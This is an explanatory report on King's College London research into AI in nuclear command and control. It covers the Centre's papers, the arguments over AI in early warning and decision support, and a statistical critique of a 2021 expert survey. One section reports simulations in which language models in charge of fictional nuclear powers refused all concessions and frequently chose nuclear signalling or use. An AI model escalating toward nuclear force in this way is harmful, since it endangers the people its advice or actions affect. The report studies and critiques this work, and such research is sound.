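# King's College London's Centre for Science and Security Studies on AI in nuclear command and control

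## What is CSSS, and which of its work concerns AI in nuclear command and control?

The Centre for Science and Security Studies (CSSS) is a research and teaching group at King's College London that works on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and efforts to limit them. Between 2020 and 2024 it published several papers on how new technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI), could affect nuclear stability. A smaller part of that work concerns nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, people, procedures and links a state uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and send orders to its nuclear forces.

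CSSS is part of the university's School of Security Studies and draws on two departments, War Studies and Defence Studies. It brings together scientists and specialists in politics, international relations and history, and it hosts postgraduate students and visiting fellows from government and business. The list of subjects at the front of Williams's *Remaining relevant* (2020), one of the Centre's papers on nuclear diplomacy, includes weapons proliferation, disarmament, nuclear security, space security and terrorism, but not AI. An older staff profile, nonproliferation.eu's *King's College London*, similarly lists people who study sanctions, Iran's nuclear programme, insider threats and biological weapons, though one lecturer, Jack McDonald, works on the law and ethics of autonomous weapons. King's College London's *King's Centre for Science and Security Studies welcomes new leadership*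 (2021) introduces the co-directors who took over in May 2021, arms control scholar Hassan Elbahtimy and biosecurity scholar Filippa Lentzos.

Work on AI and nuclear weapons was a sideline for the Centre and depended heavily on Heather Williams, a lecturer there until 2022, who wrote or co-wrote five of the six relevant publications.

### From a sensor to an order

The chain from a first warning to a launch order has five steps, and the American version is the best documented. The first step is detection. Satellites with infrared sensors pick up the heat of a rocket motor soon after launch, and ground radars find the missile some minutes later, once it has climbed above their horizon. Agahi notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) that existing early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. Machine learning, in which a program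 derives its own rules from examples, could help tell an attacking missile from a space launch, a large fire or sunlight glinting off cloud.

The next step is assessment. Officers at a warning centre compare the satellite and radar data, work out how many missiles there are and where they will land, and judge how sure they can be that the attack is real. Intelligence also matters, because a launch report means something different if the adversary has also sent its submarines to sea and dispersed its bombers. Machine learning could merge these feeds and search intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) data for signs of preparation. In 2020, Williams had in mind programs of this kind, which would pick out the important items from masses of collected data, find patterns and anomalies, and predict how an adversary will respond to a given action.

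In the third step, commanders advise the leader on what they believe is happening and which responses are available. AI would be used here for decision support, meaning tools that sort information, forecast or set out options but do not decide. One tool might estimate how the other side would react to each option, and another might condense a hundred intelligence reports into a page.

Then the leader decides. In the United States, only the president has that authority. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and detection, assessment and briefing use up part of that time. AI would take over this step only if a state allowed a program to order a launch. Otherwise, it would affect the decision by shaping what the leader had already seen and heard.

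Finally, staff encode the order and send it over several separate links to missile crews, submarines and bombers, and the crews check that it is authentic before acting. Machine learning could route messages around damaged links or spot an intruder on the network. Neither use would affect the order's content, but a fault in either could delay it.

How much the minutes matter depends on the state. Britain keeps its whole arsenal on submarines, so a prime minister can wait out an attack and respond afterwards. A government that plans to fire its land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them cannot wait, so it gains more from faster or clearer warning and from avoiding false warnings.

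Engineers have automated parts of this chain since the Cold War, and people often call that older software "AI" too. Rule-based automation follows written conditions, such as raising an alarm if a heat source exceeds a set brightness and moves along a missile's path. When it is wrong, an engineer can read the rule to find out why. Training sets the internal values of a machine-learning system, so nobody writes its rules, and its behaviour on cases unlike its training examples is hard to predict. Large language models are machine-learning systems that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text. They are much better suited to assessment and advice, which involve reports and options, than to detecting rocket plumes.

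All but one of the CSSS papers came out before ChatGPT made language models familiar in late 2022, and the AI they describe as helpful is mostly pattern recognition in large datasets. A reader who pictures a conversational system will misjudge what the papers recommend.

### Stability and the human in the loop

Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side in a crisis has, or thinks it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first. The classic threat to it is vulnerability, because a government that believes an enemy could destroy its missiles on the ground, or cut its links to them, has a motive to fire while it still can. NC3 matters because a false warning can create that motive even when there is no attack.

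CSSS sometimes used the term more loosely. In *Weapons of Mass Distortion*, Favaro (2021) asked whether a technology would make a crisis between the United Kingdom and another nuclear power more or less likely to escalate past the nuclear threshold. That test covers disinformation and confusion as well as weapons that could disarm an opponent.

Strategic stability is the broader condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first or to race for arms. A technology can reduce one of these incentives and increase the other. For example, if a surveillance system lets one state track another's mobile missiles, the first may feel calmer in a crisis, while the second may spend the next decade building more missiles or better-hidden ones. Williams (2024), in *The nuclear order and emerging technologies*, expects this second reaction because states that rely on nuclear weapons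 want forces that can survive an attack, and they may improve their arsenals when technology puts that survival in doubt.

"Human in the loop" means that a system cannot take a given action, here a nuclear launch, without a human decision. The requirement is narrower than it sounds, because it applies to only one of five steps. A state could meet it in full while software detected an enemy launch, merged the intelligence and drafted the options, leaving the leader to decide using information that no person had put together.

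### The publications, 2020 to 2024

The earliest item, *Escalation by Tweet* (Williams and Drew, July 2020), examines whether social media could drive states in a crisis towards war, and does not cover AI. The US Department of Defense and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, paid $175,000 for the project. According to the project's web page, King's College London's *Twitter Escalation*, the team studied crises from 2018 to 2020, held a workshop in May 2019 with participants from countries including Estonia, Russia, the United States and China, and ran a simulation in which three groups of master's students played through a crisis. A second simulation followed a year later. Williams and Drew found the United States more exposed than its adversaries to disinformation on Twitter and advised leaders to stay off the platform during a crisis. They also compared modern escalation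 to a web more than a ladder, meaning that a crisis need not escalate through a predictable series of steps. The report is relevant here because the Centre's later work extended its concern about bad information reaching leaders in a crisis to deepfakes and satellites.

In *Remaining relevant*, published in August 2020, Williams argued that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, would become irrelevant if its members kept ignoring emerging technologies. The paper includes AI among these technologies, along with cyber operations, hypersonic missiles, space systems, bitcoin and quantum computing. It gives three examples of how technology changes nuclear risk. One is an attack on satellites that carry both conventional and nuclear communications, where the victim cannot know which the attacker was targeting. Another is intrusive cyber defence that looks like offence.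 The third, AI for intelligence analysis, is the hopeful one, although the same pages cite a warning from the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons that machine learning could leave leaders less time to think.

In early 2021, Williams and Jessica Cox, NATO's director of nuclear policy, argued in "The Unavoidable Technology" that AI can strengthen nuclear stability. The article is the only item with AI as its single subject. Favaro and Williams (2021) list it as CSSS research, but it appeared in an outside journal, *The Washington Quarterly*, and Cox worked for NATO.

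That list comes from written evidence that Marina Favaro and Williams sent on 12 May 2021 to a parliamentary inquiry into technology and British foreign policy. The evidence deals with nuclear command more directly than most of the Centre's papers. Favaro and Williams acknowledge that many scholars expect AI in nuclear command to add to misunderstanding in a crisis, name early warning as a use that might contribute to security, and urge NATO members to commit to a human in the loop. They also preview the Centre's largest study on the subject, *Weapons of Mass Distortion*, for which 61 experts scored ten technologies on their likely effect in a crisis. The study's inside pages are dated May 2021, but Favaro (2021), in a shorter version titled *Emerging technologies and nuclear stability*, says it was published in June.

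Two of the ten technologies in the survey, AI-powered cyber operations and AI for ISR, have AI in their names. Others, such as deepfakes and swarms of robots, depend on it. The survey doesn't list AI for early warning or AI that advises a leader. The closest entry is AI for ISR, which covers gathering and analysing information about an adversary. That information contributes to nuclear command and control but is only part of it, so citing the survey as expert opinion on AI in nuclear command overstates what it covers.

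In September 2022 King's was a partner in a three-day conference at Wilton Park, a British venue for closed policy discussions. The provisional programme, Wilton Park's *Emerging technologies and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2022), lists AI, biotechnology and cyber as the three "technologies of concern" for one session. Another session was to discuss how AI, machine learning and other technologies affect crisis stability. Williams was to help open the meeting and Favaro was to speak on crisis instability. The programme does not give a King's affiliation for either of them or for any other speaker.

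Favaro was a consultant to CSSS while she held a research post at the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg. Before that, she ran a programme on emerging technologies at BASIC, a British think tank, and worked as an analyst at RAND Europe. Williams, who took her doctorate in War Studies at King's, was already on a fellowship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when she co-signed the evidence to Parliament. She left King's in 2022 and went on to direct the Project on Nuclear Issues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington.

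The Centre nevertheless published her next paper on the theme, *The nuclear order and emerging technologies*, in February 2024, with money from the MacArthur Foundation, which had also funded *Remaining relevant*. In it, Williams returns to the NPT and describes four ways new technologies could strain the treaty: by making weaker states rely more on nuclear weapons, by feeding an arms race, by opening new routes to the bomb, and by escaping arms control because inspectors can't count software the way they count missiles. The argument covers hypersonic weapons, space systems and 3D printing as well as AI, and Williams presents the case for AI as a stabiliser in a single clause.

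Most of these papers are written for diplomats, who can sensibly discuss "emerging technologies" as a class in a treaty forum. That category is much less useful to an officer deciding whether a classifier should process satellite data before it reaches a warning centre, and apart from the article with Cox, the Centre's publications contain little detail that would help with that decision.

### 2025 and 2026

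The Centre still lists the effect of emerging technology on arms control among its research themes, but none of the 2025 and 2026 news items on its King's College London page concerns AI in nuclear command. They cover other subjects, such as a grant to study health disinformation in the Canadian Arctic and a call for papers on military innovation. The clearest sign of nuclear work under the Centre's name is *The NPT Briefing Book*, a reference volume for diplomats that King's College London published "for its Centre for Science and Security Studies" in April 2026.

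CSSS's standing is less clear than it was. King's launched a Centre for Nuclear Strategy and Security (CNSS) in the Department of War Studies in 2025, and by 2 December 2026 the CSSS web address led to a description of the new centre. That suggests CNSS has taken over at least some of CSSS's role, though the Briefing Book shows the CSSS name still in use in spring 2026. CNSS lists its subjects as proliferation, competition among nuclear powers, the safety of arsenals and the place of nuclear weapons in current conflicts, and does not mention AI.

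Other institutions have meanwhile taken up the narrower question. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute published *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025). Hays's *On the Precipice* (2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, covers AI in the modernisation of NC3, and the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) discusses how to make human control work in practice. At King's, the most prominent recent research on AI and nuclear crises is by Kenneth Payne of the Department of Defence Studies, who had language models play out simulated confrontations. The university's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), credits the study to Payne's department, one of the two on which CSSS draws, and not to the Centre.

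## Would AI in early warning and decision support make a nuclear crisis safer or more dangerous?

AI could make a nuclear crisis safer by helping a warning centre recognise a false alarm, or more dangerous by wrongly convincing officers or a leader that an attack was real. Researchers disagree about which effect would be larger, and there has never been a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states to learn from.

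### The case for using AI

The main optimistic work linked to the Centre is Cox and Williams's *The Unavoidable Technology* (2021). Favaro and Williams briefly made a similar case in their evidence to Parliament. They noted that multinational companies develop much of the new technology, outside any one government's control. They argued that Britain could not go back to a time before AI, so it had to decide which uses to encourage. They also held that whether a technology is good or bad depends on how it is used, and they named early warning and arms control verification as uses of AI that might contribute to security.

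A government cannot keep AI out of the economy, but it could refuse to put machine learning in the nuclear command systems it owns. Keeping it out of everything connected to those systems would be much harder. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that the US Air Force alone has more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and that a huge number of other military networks and sensors feed into them or could. The Association expects AI to spread through both groups over the next decade. A president could then receive a warning shaped by AI even if the warning system itself contained none.

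AI in early warning would prevent a close call if it recognised a fire or a reflection before officers reported an attack. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) adds that AI could make second-strike forces, which are meant to survive an attack and hit back, more resilient. A government that trusts those forces has less reason to act on a doubtful warning.

For arms control, a program could search satellite photographs for new silos or launchers and pass likely finds to an analyst. Mistakes do less harm here because inspectors have weeks to check again. Verification is therefore the safest part of the optimistic case, although it does little to help in a crisis that has already begun.

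### Johnson's case against

Favaro and Williams cited James Johnson for the opposing view of AI in nuclear command. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*, Johnson (2020) argued that AI would change little in isolation but would make existing dangers worse, above all by speeding up war. He compared this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms helped wipe about a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. Unlike financial markets, two rival militaries have no authority above them that can impose safeguards.

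Johnson expected the temptation to automate retaliation to be strongest in states least sure that their forces would survive a first strike, and he named China, North Korea, Pakistan and perhaps Russia. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, also links the risks a state will take with AI to its confidence in its second-strike forces. The governments most likely to adopt AI early may therefore also have the strongest reasons to act quickly on a warning.

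Another of Johnson's examples is VRYAN, a Soviet computer program meant to warn leaders of an American first strike. Officials often fed it biased data, and its output deepened the Kremlin's fear that the United States was seeking the ability to strike first. VRYAN did not use machine learning, but a modern system trained on biased reports would have the same weakness. Johnson also pointed out that copies of an AI system could all fail at once and keep failing, whereas people seldom make the same mistake in the same way.

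He also doubted that better intelligence would calm anyone. He argued that all sides would need equal access to it, confidence in its accuracy and benign intentions. Those conditions seem right for surveillance that could help one state find and destroy another's missiles, but they are too strict for false alarms. A country that can tell a reflection from a missile launch is safer whether or not its rival can do the same.

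Johnson allowed that AI might offset human failings such as groupthink, and that an adversary unsure what an AI-equipped opponent would do might act more cautiously. Horowitz likewise thinks the risks of AI could encourage caution.

### Petrov and the arithmetic of false alarms

On 26 September 1983, alarms at Serpukhov-15, a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow, indicated that the United States had launched five Minuteman missiles, as the Pacific Research Institute's *In the Age of AI, Will Machines Start a Nuke War?* recounts. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off high cloud as missile launches. Petrov later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

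Parke (2023) asks whether Petrov would have made the same decision with AI in the system. A program trained on enough reflections could have dismissed the one that caused the false alarm, so he might never have had to decide. A program with no such reflections in its training data might have reported an attack with high confidence, making it harder for Petrov to doubt the warning. His best argument, that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, came from general knowledge rather than the satellite data.

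A calculation with hypothetical figures helps show how much an alarm should change anyone's mind. Suppose the chance of an attack in any given period is one in a million. A sensor detects 99.9% of attacks and raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 periods without an attack.

Over a billion periods, there would be 1,000 attacks. The sensor would catch 999 of them but also raise about 100,000 false alarms, so the chance that any given alarm was real would be about 1%.

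Now add a second sensor with the same rates, whose errors are independent of the first one's. It would confirm 998 of the 999 detected attacks but repeat only about ten of the 100,000 false alarms. When both sensors raised the alarm, the chance of an attack would be about 99%. That improvement depends almost entirely on the independence of the errors:

| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that the second repeats | Chance of attack when both raise the alarm |
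|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (independent errors) | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% |
| All | 1% |

The same glare can mislead both a satellite and a program that rereads its data, so the program does not count as an independent second sensor. Two warning centres that run the same model can also make the same mistake, even if each has its own satellites. Software can still help by removing false alarms, but if it removed nine in ten of them from a single sensor, the chance that an alarm was real would rise only from 1% to 9%. Agreement from a radar that works on a different physical principle is much stronger evidence, and a state that used AI to justify doing without the radar would be worse off.

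The starting estimate of how likely an attack is matters as much as the sensors. In a severe crisis, leaders might reasonably put that chance at one in a thousand, and one alarm from the same sensor would then raise it to 91%. A forecasting tool such as a modern VRYAN could cause the same jump by wrongly indicating to a government that its enemy was preparing to strike. An alarm that deserved little belief would then look nearly conclusive, even though the sensors were no less accurate than before.

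For this reason, NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, seems too generous about AI for decision support. It rates this use as relatively low-risk and likely to be stabilising, though in need of more research, and reserves its strongest warning for automated retaliatory launch. Automated launch is plainly the worse idea, but "decision support" covers both a tool that condenses reports and one that predicts an enemy's intentions, and the second can do great harm even if it has no power to launch weapons.

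Governments also differ over whether they fear missed attacks or false alarms more. Johnson describes China as especially worried about missed attacks. Engineers can make any detector miss fewer attacks by accepting more false alarms. Machine learning may improve this trade-off, but a government could use the whole improvement to catch more attacks and still have as many false alarms as before.

### Testing, opacity and automation bias

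To show with 95% confidence that a system's false-alarm rate is no higher than one in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 independent trials without a false alarm. That is feasible for harmless events, because satellites detect fires and reflections all the time and have recorded thousands of space launches and missile tests. But there are no recordings of a large nuclear attack, so developers have to train and test on simulated attacks.

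Fishberg (2025) argues in *Is AI "Worth the Squeeze" for NC3?* that good average performance is not enough in nuclear command and that systems need guarantees about the worst case. Such guarantees are hard to give because a simulation covers only the events its designers thought of, and the Soviet false alarm in 1983 came from an event that the system's designers had not handled. The chapter appeared in a volume from the CSIS project that Williams now directs.

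Johnson also gives an everyday example of an unexpected error, in which an algorithm mistook a baby's toothbrush for a baseball bat. Image recognition has improved a lot since then, and a current system would probably get that picture right. But an officer still can't use better average accuracy to predict which unfamiliar case will produce the next mistake.

Opacity makes such mistakes harder to catch. An officer who cannot see why a program has classified a signal as a missile can check little except the raw data. One answer is that human judgement is often opaque too, and Petrov described his decision partly as a gut feeling. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, proposes judging AI decision support by its value relative to what a president would have without it. That is a fair test, but showing that a tool passes it would take trials in which experienced staff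 assess the same ambiguous warnings with and without the tool.

Those trials would also have to measure automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Johnson fears that planners will come to treat an algorithm's judgement as equal or superior to a person's. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* counters that political leaders are too confident in their own judgement to follow a machine blindly on the most important decision of their lives. Horowitz thinks the bias may weaken as users gain experience.

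It is plausible that leaders would be sceptical of AI, but automation bias would do more damage among the officers on watch, because several people handle a warning before a president sees it. The Arms Control Association is concerned about false confidence in the information that reaches leaders, and a sceptical president cannot correct for software if nobody mentions that it contributed to the briefing. Experience may not protect the officers either, because users learn to stop checking a tool that is right night after night, unless their commanders run drills in which it is deliberately made to give wrong answers.

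### Time to decide

AI does not shorten a missile's flight, so if software cut the assessment of a warning from five minutes to one, the leader would have four more minutes to think. This partly answers Johnson's worry about speed. Ford argues that more AI decision support could help a president under this kind of time pressure.

It is less certain that leaders would keep those minutes. Commanders might plan for a faster response or use the time to refine strike options. Faster conventional fighting could also make a government decide sooner, and with less preparation, whether to use nuclear weapons, which is closer to what Johnson had in mind. AI seems likely to give a leader more time in an isolated false alarm, like Petrov's, than in a war where both sides are already using it to fight faster.

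Expert opinion has not moved much closer to Cox and Williams's view. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, used a chatbot to search for works published since 2022 and found that the prevailing view of AI in nuclear weapons systems was negative, mainly because of the risk of accidental or inadvertent escalation. A chatbot search is a rough measure of opinion, and Lin saw benefits in using AI for planning and maintenance. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, is closer to Cox and Williams, arguing that AI in early warning could help prevent escalation, but only if governments understand the risks better.

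### Payne's simulated crises

Much of the newest evidence concerns language models, so it is mainly relevant to advice to leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of fictional nuclear powers. The study came from the Defence Studies Department at King's, not CSSS.

The models played 21 games over 329 turns, against one another and against copies of themselves. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to full-scale nuclear war.

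No model chose one of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. The mildest action the models chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7% of actions. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four games against other models and rarely crossed the nuclear threshold, but with one it won six games of eight and crossed the threshold in every game. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories, because no scenario was played both with and without a deadline. Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because the game's random accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it.

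The announcement by King's College London gives 95% for both mutual nuclear signalling and tactical nuclear use, yet describes tactical use as less common. According to Payne's paper, both sides signalled in 95% of games, and at least one side crossed the threshold for tactical use in 95%. Tactical use was less common than signalling when each model is counted separately. Claude crossed the threshold in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%, while each signalled in at least 93%. The tactical figures may overstate nuclear use, because Payne counted every action above the threshold, including two that his own list defines as threats.

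### Did the game reward escalation?

Payne's rules gave the models reasons to escalate. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference in force, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats of strategic attack counted for little in the scoring until one side had crossed the tactical threshold. The scenario texts also encouraged escalation, warning one leader that backing down would lose allies and another that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". Refusing to make concessions was therefore, to some extent, a good way to play the game.

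In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tested a different design, in which AI players set their own goals and described their own moves. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times, and they do not know whether the goals or the freedom to invent moves explains the results.

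The rules cannot fully explain Payne's results, however, because two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns under the same scoring and never went beyond nuclear signalling. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that training texts also matter, since published nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat. They add that such games provide data about language models, not human leaders.

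A test without territory to win produced much lower figures. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Each model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% and 23% of its escalation answers. These were single questions, so the rates are not directly comparable with Payne's. Jensen and colleagues also put every question to every model five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. They cite Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

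For decision support, this inconsistency may matter more than a general tendency to escalate. Officers can allow for a tool that they know tends to recommend force, but an officer who asks once, in one language and with one description of the deadline, cannot know that a second try would have produced different advice. Anyone using such a tool would at least need to repeat the question, vary the wording and compare several models.

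Payne's simulations cannot show how often a real government with AI advice would use nuclear weapons, because his models gave the orders themselves. A human adviser or president could ignore a model's suggestion, ask for another or never read it. His games also don't test the pattern-recognition software that Favaro and Williams had in mind for early warning. League and Dawson want researchers to study what mixed teams of people and AI do with a model's answers, which is a more useful experiment for decision support than Payne's.

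## What did the 2021 expert survey find, and how far can it be trusted?

The 61 experts who answered Favaro's survey in early 2021 were most worried about deepfakes and interference with satellites, and they thought AI for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance would help on balance. The survey is a useful record of what specialists believed at the time, but it is weaker evidence for ranking the technologies.

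### From 21 technologies to ten

Favaro asked which technologies could, within ten years, worsen an existing crisis between Britain and another nuclear state, not which might start one. Her pilot study in June 2020 had identified 21 relevant technologies from interviews and earlier research. To shorten the list, she used four categories from the nuclear policy scholar James Acton: precise non-nuclear weapons, non-nuclear attacks on NC3, interceptors and information-gathering. She added a fifth, "wormhole escalation", from the analyst Rebecca Hersman, to cover sudden jumps from low-level conflict to the nuclear level. This allowed her to include deepfakes, which did not easily fit any of Acton's categories. She revised the list again after experts criticised the design in a 90-minute workshop in November 2020.

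The survey cannot settle the dispute over AI decision support because the final list left out AI that advises on or orders a launch.

### What the experts scored

The survey used STREAM, a method that RAND researchers developed for transport planning. Experts score technologies on their likely impact and the barriers to their use. Favaro's version had 14 questions, and she knew of no earlier use of the method in nuclear policy.

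Eight questions concerned impact. Experts judged whether a technology could deliver or enable a disarming first strike, and answered three follow-up questions on this. They also scored how far it could strengthen or erode NC3, its effect on decision time and awareness in a crisis, its potential to spread false information, and the defences against it. The other six questions concerned feasibility in Britain. They covered how advanced the technology was there and how far money, staffing, regulation, law and ethics, or technical problems might hold it back.

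Of the 61 respondents, 58% placed themselves in the policy community and 42% in science and technology. Favaro asked them to score only the technologies they knew well, and they scored an average of 3.8 technologies each. If the responses were evenly spread, each technology received about 23 sets of scores, but the published results do not include a count for each one.

She then averaged five of the impact questions into an impact score and the five questions about barriers into a feasibility score. A high impact score means the technology is more destabilising, and a high feasibility score means it faces fewer obstacles in Britain.

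| Technology | Cluster | Impact | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetic anti-satellite weapons | Compress | 3.84 | 2.68 |
| Satellite jamming and spoofing | Distort | 3.75 | 3.68 |
| Hypersonic missiles | Compress | 3.73 | 3.30 |
| Deepfakes | Distort | 3.71 | 3.62 |
| AI-powered cyber operations | Compress | 3.69 | 3.05 |
| Satellites that approach other satellites | Compress | 3.58 | 3.29 |
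| Swarm robotics | Compress | 3.20 | 3.23 |
| Directed-energy weapons, such as lasers | Thwart | 2.83 | 3.41 |
| AI for ISR | Illuminate | 2.75 | 3.74 |
| Small satellites for ISR | Illuminate | 2.44 | 4.29 |

The choice of questions affects these figures. Favaro left the three follow-up questions out of the average because they overlapped with the one on first strikes, but one of them was about how likely the technology's use was to provoke a nuclear response. That is very close to what she set out to learn. The question on false information made up a fifth of the impact score, and deepfakes were almost certain to score high on it.

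The answer scales may also affect the scores. According to her annex, yes-or-no answers ran from 0 to 1 and the rest from 1 to 5. If she averaged them without rescaling, unanimous agreement that a technology could enable a disarming first strike would add only 0.2 to its impact score, while answers to any other question could change the score by up to 0.8.

### How k-means formed the clusters

Favaro grouped the technologies with k-means clustering, a simple machine-learning method. It treats each technology as a point, with one coordinate for each question, so technologies that received similar answers lie close together. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, k. The program picks k starting centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the average position of its points. It repeats the last two steps until no point changes cluster.

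The quantity it tries to minimise is the sum of the squared distances between the points and the centres of their clusters:

Σⱼ Σᵢ∈Cⱼ ‖xᵢ − mⱼ‖²

Here xᵢ is a technology's set of scores, Cⱼ is a cluster and mⱼ is its centre. Chen and Witten (2022) explain in *Selective inference for k-means clustering* that the procedure reliably reaches a local optimum, which may not be the best grouping overall. Different starting centres can therefore produce different clusters.

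A rough check using only the table's two columns of averages gives a sum of about 0.72 for the published clusters. Pairing directed-energy weapons with AI for ISR and leaving small satellites on their own gives a tighter fit, at about 0.57. Favaro clustered on the answers to separate questions, so this does not prove a mistake. But the report includes only the averages, so readers cannot reproduce her clusters or see how easily they would change.

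She called the algorithm a "black box" and asked seven of the respondents to help interpret its output. K-means is more transparent than that term suggests, since comparing the cluster centres question by question would show how the clusters differ. The names "distort", "compress", "thwart" and "illuminate" are human interpretations, and other readers of the same data might have chosen different ones.

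### What each cluster could do to NC3

The "distort" cluster contains deepfakes, satellite jamming and satellite spoofing. Jamming blocks or disrupts a signal, while spoofing sends a receiver a false one. Nuclear states use satellites to detect missile launches, carry orders and check compliance with arms control treaties, so interference could leave a government unsure whether an attack was under way.

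A deepfake could do similar harm if it entered a classified intelligence feed, even if leaders didn't believe it. Favaro worried that leaders who had to assume their sources were compromised might act blindly and perhaps strike first. But getting a forgery into such a feed is much harder than posting one online, and the survey did not score the two separately.

The five technologies in the "compress" category could speed up a conflict or help disarm an opponent. Anti-satellite missiles could destroy early-warning satellites, and a satellite that approaches another might be there to repair or disable it. AI could help hackers write convincing phishing emails and search for weaknesses in networks. Experts rated hypersonic missiles the most likely of the ten technologies to enable a disarming strike or provoke a nuclear response, and thought they would reduce decision time the most. Some also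 thought hypersonic missiles were overhyped.

"Thwart" contains only directed-energy weapons, which might one day shoot down missiles. A state whose missiles could no longer get through might fear losing its ability to retaliate and so feel pressure to use them early. Future ground-based lasers might also reach GPS satellites.

The "illuminate" cluster consists of AI for ISR and small satellites. The experts judged that only these two technologies could both strengthen and erode NC3. AI can turn sensor data into usable intelligence quickly enough to help in a crisis. But it also adds errors, biases and weaknesses that its operators may not see, and an enemy can reduce its users' awareness of what is happening by feeding it false data. On balance, the experts expected both technologies to strengthen NC3 and give leaders more time. They also noted that these technologies support those in the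 "distort" cluster.

### Do the scores support the ranking?

An average score is a poor measure of a technology that could both strengthen and erode NC3. If half the experts thought AI for ISR would greatly strengthen NC3 and half thought it would greatly erode it, the average would fall in the middle of the scale, just as it would if everyone expected no effect. AI for ISR scored 2.75 for impact, close to the midpoint of 3, and Favaro classed it as "lower impact". A government deciding whether to buy such a system would also want to know how widely the answers varied and under what conditions experts expected it to fail.

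The case for "distort" as the most worrying cluster rests mainly on feasibility, where it averages 3.65 against 3.11 for "compress". Its average impact is only slightly higher, at 3.73 against 3.61, and most of that difference disappears if swarm robotics is removed. Kinetic anti-satellite weapons had the highest impact score of any technology, but the top five on impact are within 0.15 points of one another. If individual experts typically differed from the average by 0.7 points, then with 23 scores per technology, gaps of up to about 0.4 could easily be due to chance.

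But the feasibility scores are for Britain. Favaro treated the UK as a proxy for other states and did not score what its adversaries could do. This is a serious limitation for anti-satellite weapons, which the United States, Russia, China and India had all tested successfully by then. British budgets and legal objections would not stop Russia from hitting a warning satellite with a missile. The low feasibility score for AI-powered cyber operations has the same problem, since experts cited training needs and the law of armed conflict as limits on British use.

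King's College London announced the study in *Emerging technologies could risk catastrophic nuclear escalation* (2021), which omitted these qualifications and described the "distort" technologies simply as "the most dangerous".

### The significance tests

Favaro ran significance tests and found a significant difference between every pair of technologies from different clusters. She took this as further evidence that the groups were distinct. But k-means had already grouped the technologies by how similar they were on the same scores, so some difference between the clusters was guaranteed.

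Chen and Witten demonstrated the problem with 2,000 simulated datasets that contained no real groups. They sorted each dataset into three clusters and applied an ordinary test, which found differences between clusters far too often. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (2020), Gao, Bien and Witten found the same problem with another clustering method. It persisted even when they used separate data for the test, because researchers still have to use that data to decide which cluster each observation belongs to.

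A repeat of Favaro's survey could avoid this problem by keeping the ten technologies in their existing clusters. Favaro could ask a new group of experts to score the technologies, then test whether the clusters still differed.

A common correction for testing all 33 pairs of technologies from different clusters would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0015. Favaro reported p-values below 0.01 for all but one pair, so it is unclear how many would meet the lower threshold. The exception, deepfakes paired with satellites that approach other satellites, had a p-value of 0.018 and would fail.

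The scores are still meaningful. Small satellites and anti-satellite missiles differ by 1.4 points on impact, a gap large enough that no statistical test is needed to believe experts see them differently. But the headline finding depends on the boundary between "distort" and "compress", which is much less secure.

### Favaro's caveats and her reply to critics

Favaro acknowledged several weaknesses. She and her colleagues recruited experts through their own contacts, who may therefore share the same assumptions. She warned that hype can mislead experts both in choosing technologies to score and in scoring them. In STREAM, experts also score technologies one at a time, and the scores do not capture how an adversary would respond. In a real crisis, a deepfake might appear while satellites were being jammed, and the combination could be worse than either alone.

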